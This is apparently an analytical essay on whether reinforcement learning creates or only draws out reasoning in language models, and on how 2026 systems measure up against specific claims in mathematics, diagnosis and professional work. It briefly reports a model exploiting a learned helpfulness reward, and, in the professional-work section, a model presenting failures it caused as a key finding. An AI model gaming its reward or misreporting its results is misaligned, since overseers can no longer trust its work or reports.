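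Training can raise one measure and lower the other. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems in a single attempt, and so a 92% chance of solving each in 256 attempts. Training then raises its single-attempt chance to 50% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the second. Its average single-attempt score rises from 1% to 25%, but its chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls from 92% to less than 3%.

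Some of the base models' successes could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. They found the same pattern in coding, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

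Other experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning draws on abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training but solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single problem significantly improved mathematical reasoning, even though one problem can't teach a model much mathematics.

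Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on a few word choices. Training had raised a small model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next words differed. This changed about 4% of the text and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. Inserting words like "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

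A few substituted words can make a large difference, just as a grandmaster who chose one move in 25 for a club player could turn many losses into wins. Each substitution also changes everything the base model writes after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that the base model already had 96% of the ability it needed.

Whether the base model "already had" the ability depends on how many attempts count. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any proof. Someone would also have to recognise the correct attempt, which is hard without an answer key. If the claim is specified to allow one attempt per problem, a model whose success rate rises from 1% to 50% has gained the ability.

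The strongest argument that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model is that a model gets no reward to learn from if it never succeeds, as when all 16 of its attempts at a problem are wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, presents this as a proof that the base model's latent capability sets the limit. But the limit can move during training. If a solution needs three unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, it will find the solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems that need only one of those steps raises each probability to 50%, it will find the solution about once in eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for moving the limit by choosing the order of the problems.

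Longer training also seems to help, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open. A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* that after a long training run on varied tasks, a model solved some problems that its base model failed on no matter how many attempts it had. The study of the 29 school problems also found a modest but real gain from 2,000 further steps, from 30.0% to 40.8% accuracy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model can sometimes generalise suddenly after prolonged training on a family of coding problems.

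Reinforcement learning may mostly teach models new combinations of skills they already have. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those they had trained on, and to build expressions with structures they hadn't seen. They had more trouble with deeply nested expressions, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)).

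*OMEGA* (2025) found less flexibility in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made models much better at separate skills but did not improve their performance on problems that combined finding common divisors with finding the roots of polynomials. When a problem required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The numbers game reuses the same few operations at every level, which may explain why combining skills was easier there.

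On this evidence, short training runs mostly make a model use the abilities it already has more reliably, and longer runs can add new ones. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small open models, many of them from the Qwen family, so we can infer little from it about what much longer runs do for the largest models. Reinforcement learning can in principle find strategies from scratch, as AlphaZero did, starting from random play with no human games.

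### Whether the gains spread to other kinds of reasoning

Even if training only brings out abilities a model already has, it could bring out more than the developers intended. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects.

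To find out why, the researchers trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone, in two different ways. One version learned to imitate solutions from a stronger model that wrote out its thinking. The other learned by reinforcement learning from correct answers. The figures are average scores over four tests in each row:

| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
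|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, instructions and other tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0% where the table has 51.0%, but the four scores they list average 51.0%.)

Both versions improved on reasoning outside mathematics, but imitation badly damaged the model's other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and so stays closer to what it already does.

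About two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain in the second row comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The starting score is so low that the base model may often have failed to answer in the expected format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format rather than learning to plan. The rise in coding, from 29.7% to 40.6%, is better evidence of transfer, especially because imitation lowered the coding score.

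In 2026, Yin, Fu and colleagues reported a broader comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts in each of several versions of the experiment. In one version, the prompts were mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. In another, the prompts were open-ended chat requests, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, scored the replies without seeing a correct answer.

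| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Open-ended conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics greatly improved coding but had no effect on graduate-level science. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20% with either kind of training, so the improvement was not only due to tidier answers.

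The chat training improved mathematics even though it contained no reward for solving mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference model may score correct and well-reasoned replies higher anyway. But the similarity of the two columns also supports the idea that training draws out existing ability. If very different kinds of training improve mathematics by nearly the same amount, they probably didn't teach the mathematics. Most of the gain on problems with checkable answers also appeared within the first 1,000 prompts.

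Training on mathematics can therefore improve some reasoning that nobody trained for, but the clearest gains are in coding, which is closely related to mathematics and common in pretraining data. These experiments provide much less evidence about diagnosing an unfamiliar fault or working out what another person believes. A claim about the full range of human reasoning would need evidence of transfer to abilities like those.

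### How much of this is accidental

Companies now try hard to produce reasoning, so one can fairly object that little of it arises by accident. DeepSeek's researchers chose problems that require reasoning, told the model to think before answering, and dropped base models and methods that didn't work. Their experiment shows reasoning that is incidental only in the weakest sense, that nobody wrote the mechanism that produces it.

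Even so, the researchers needed only a way to check solutions, not a definition of reasoning. But a reliable check is a partial specification, and many kinds of reasoning have no such check. When the researchers instead trained a model with a learned measure of helpfulness, its reward kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell, because it had learned to exploit the measure. Guo and colleagues accept that writing and other tasks without dependable rewards remain an open problem for their method.

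Pretraining and the chat experiment are better examples of unplanned reasoning, although people selected the data in both cases. Without seeing the training data, outsiders can't tell which abilities of the largest current models were planned. A company could find out by omitting one kind of reasoning, such as working out what other people believe, from its reinforcement learning and testing the model on new problems of that kind before and after. Pretraining would still have included many stories about people with mistaken beliefs, so an improvement would show that reinforcement learning on other problems had extended to this kind or brought out an ability the model already had, but not that the model had developed the ability from nothing.

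## Judging today's systems against the specification

A system meets a claim about its answers if it can do what the claim describes, whether or not anybody planned the ability. People still tend to use a label instead of a specific claim. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. It is hard to say what would prove him wrong. The four claims in this table fill in all five blanks, so evidence can count for or against them.

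| Blank | A. New puzzles | B. Hard problems with checkable answers | C. Open-ended professional work | D. Human-like reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of reasoning | Finding unstated rules and planning with them | Mathematical research and medical diagnosis | Planning, analysing and presenting research | Simple deduction and everyday choices |
| Whose | The average member of the public who took the test | An individual mathematician and a general physician | Employees of Epoch AI | Participants in psychology experiments |
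| What must match | Answers, including how efficiently the player reaches them | Answers | The quality of the finished work | Errors and procedure |
| Tests and conditions | ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's own memory features | Research-level problems; simulated patients, with reference works allowed | Real tasks from Epoch AI's work, marked by hand | Problems unlike any in the training data |
| Pass mark | At least the average person's score | At least the expert's success rate | Good enough to accept without changes | As close to people as one group of people is to another |

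On present evidence, the best systems meet A and B but not C or D. Changing a single blank can alter each verdict:

| Claim | Verdict | One blank filled in differently | Verdict then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Pass mark: right on repeated tries and altered versions | Not shown |
| B | Met | Whose: specialists who can consult colleagues | Untested for diagnosis |
| C | Not met | Whose: a contractor instead of an employee | Met on one task |
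| D | Not met | What must match: correct answers alone | Met, at least for simple deduction |

### New puzzles

Claim A is the easiest to judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, while OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Even with the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, well above that estimate.

The claim covers only turn-based games on a grid. It does not cover reliability, which was the best models' weakness on *Humanity's First Exam*. A stricter version of claim A that required consistent success would need a human score measured under the same rule.

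### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best score was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best systems. For comparison, Epoch AI gave teams of mathematicians and strong students a sample of easier FrontierMath problems in 2025, and the average team solved 19% of them in four and a half hours.

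AI has been solving open problems as well as benchmark questions, whose answers are already known. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The recent solutions include work by AI systems alone and by people with heavy AI assistance.

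djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for by trying one case after another. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. But the ranking measures fame, which tracks importance only loosely. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems on existing lists a crude metric, although METR also thinks AI has probably sped up mathematics.

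Judging a system by its successes also requires a count of its failures. In August OpenAI published ten results that had cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. Its October release included more of this information. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems it attempted. OpenAI supplied complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of the 372, and within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A 6% success rate is low, but nobody had solved any of these problems before, and each result took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

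The most famous result of the year needed far more human help. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

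A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

The first and third checks deal with a danger that every test shares, which is getting a correct answer to the wrong question.

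Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The October results are therefore better evidence about what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, which is evidence about an expert working with a model.

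Nobody can yet read the Riemann proof as an explanation, either. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Claim B could reasonably require proofs that other mathematicians can follow, in which case this one would not qualify. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them to do all sorts of new things.

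Open problems are also an odd way to compare AI systems with people, because a problem is open only while no mathematician has solved it, which fixes the human score at zero. The mathematicians who organised the First Proof challenge introduced the opposite bias in its first round by choosing questions they had already answered in unpublished research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI entrants solved over half of those ten questions in February, with varying amounts of human help. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second set. Carolyn Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems. Like ARC Prize's "100% solvable by humans", this figure pools the successes of several contestants.

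A fairer test would give mathematicians and AI systems the same week to work on problems that nobody had tried yet. But the verdict on mathematics still seems to hold, because Claim B requires only the success rate of an individual mathematician, and it is hard to imagine one who could fully solve more than 200 open problems across most areas of the subject.

In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required", and that the open problems they had solved were at the level of a school olympiad. By September 2026, however, his *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) described systems that were "autonomously resolving major open questions".

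Some mathematicians now see creativity in the proofs as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in two of OpenAI's October solutions, both of which he calls "deeply creative". He says the problems they solve could hardly be further apart. Finding an unexpected use for a known trick is a large part of what good mathematicians do. Inventing a new way of reasoning, as Pascal and Fermat did with probability, is a bigger step, and a claim that AI systems can do this would need other evidence.

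### Diagnosis

The medical evidence for claim B comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The AI system MAI-DxO and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases. They had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease, so the study measured how well they chose what to find out as well as what they concluded.

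| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues asked physicians not to use search engines, reference works or AI, and the physicians averaged 20%. The two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways, but access to references probably explains part of the improvement, which still leaves a gap of 47 points.

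The hard cases are a strange test for a general physician, who would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. They are also published, so a model may have seen some of them in training. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the gap there is 33 points. But the physicians scored 47% without a patient to examine or a colleague to consult. The study supports the claim that the system beats a general physician working alone from a case file, but it doesn't show that the system beats a hospital.

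### Open-ended professional work

Much professional work can't be checked like a proof or compared with a recorded diagnosis, so somebody has to judge whether the result is good enough. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, built a test of such work from tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Graders scored each task against a rubric listing what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

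In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

The failures are more informative than the averages. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart where a human designer had made a simple one. In November, the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, settled for their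 first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to improve its own draft may not help much.

One unmet requirement can be enough for an employer to send work back, so a model that scores 82% isn't necessarily 82% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues add that the models may be getting their marks from the easier items. The models were good at suggesting research directions, for example, but worse at turning them into experiments someone could run.

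A selection effect also makes the result look worse for AI. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

The verdict also depends on which people the systems are compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre, so claim C would be true of that task if it named contractors instead of employees. The choice of tasks can also reverse the order of the models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, while Epoch AI's graders put it 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

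A larger test supports the same conclusion about claim C. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare each AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system, Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. Many of these projects depend on seeing, hearing and using specialised software, so poor reasoning doesn't necessarily explain every failure.

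### Choosing between research proposals

TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), removes most of those complications. The model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must choose the better one, without having to draw anything or run any software. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that newer models scored near chance, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

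With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Tossing a coin for each pair would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and 60% was the best score among several models, which makes a lucky result more likely. The gap between the models and people is much clearer, because a judge whose true rate of agreement with the experts was 77% would almost never score as low as 60% on 92 pairs.

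TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed, so a model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right. Researchers could check by funding both proposals in each pair and comparing the results a few years later, but that would be slow and expensive. The lack of a quick, reliable way to judge results is the basic difficulty with open-ended work, both for testing models and for rewarding them in training.

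### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly. A plausible reason for the gap is that training by reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.

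At first sight, the scores fit their view. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. On the Remote Labor Index, it has risen from 2.5% to 15.8% since the test's release, partly because of better harnesses.

The best argument against a growing gap is that it may result from the scoring. A freelance project counts only if all of it is as good as the professional's. If a project had ten equally hard and independent requirements, a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in acceptable projects would mean that the system's success rate on each requirement had risen from about 69% to 83%. Another improvement of the same size, to 97%, would raise the share of acceptable projects to about 74%. The same arithmetic made multi-step reasoning seem to appear suddenly in larger models. On this view, systems are improving at open-ended work in the same pattern as in mathematics,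 a year or two later, and Fable's rise from 65% to 82% between Epoch AI's two rounds looks like part of that improvement.

Much of mathematical research is also open-ended. Nobody can check in advance which of a hundred approaches to a conjecture is worth a month's work. If models have become good at choosing among them, a lack of answer keys can't be an absolute barrier.

I don't think this argument quite succeeds. The last requirements of a project are probably the hardest, so progress may not continue in equal steps. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 65% in Epoch AI's two rounds, so the rise was not general. TASTE is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the optimistic view, because newer models failed to improve on it even though it has no all-or-nothing scoring. In mathematics, a model can also try many bad approaches easily and discard them when the proof doesn't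 work, so it may succeed without much judgement about which to try first.

How easily answers can be checked doesn't fully explain why systems perform better in some fields than in others. Programs can test software much as they check mathematical answers, yet Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Developers' choices about what to train on must matter too.

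So there is a gap, but we don't yet know whether it is growing. Epoch AI could settle much of the dispute by testing each new model over a couple of years on a fixed set of tasks, including the ones that models can already do, and giving credit for each requirement met. If the rubric scores levelled off while mathematics scores kept improving, Kapoor and colleagues would be right.

### Human errors and human steps

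Claim D fails for different reasons in different systems. Developers train general-purpose models to give correct answers, and the most accurate ones show almost no belief bias on syllogisms, a well-known human error. Centaur reproduces many human choices but was weak on logical reasoning. The evidence about internal steps is thinner and comes mostly from older models.

Claim D requires that people and the system go wrong on the same problems and about equally often. Some of the mistakes in Epoch AI's test look human, since a tired researcher might also set a limit too low and write up the consequences as a discovery, but a few such resemblances are not enough to support the claim. Epoch AI could test it cheaply by giving its tasks to a dozen new employees and comparing their errors with the models'.
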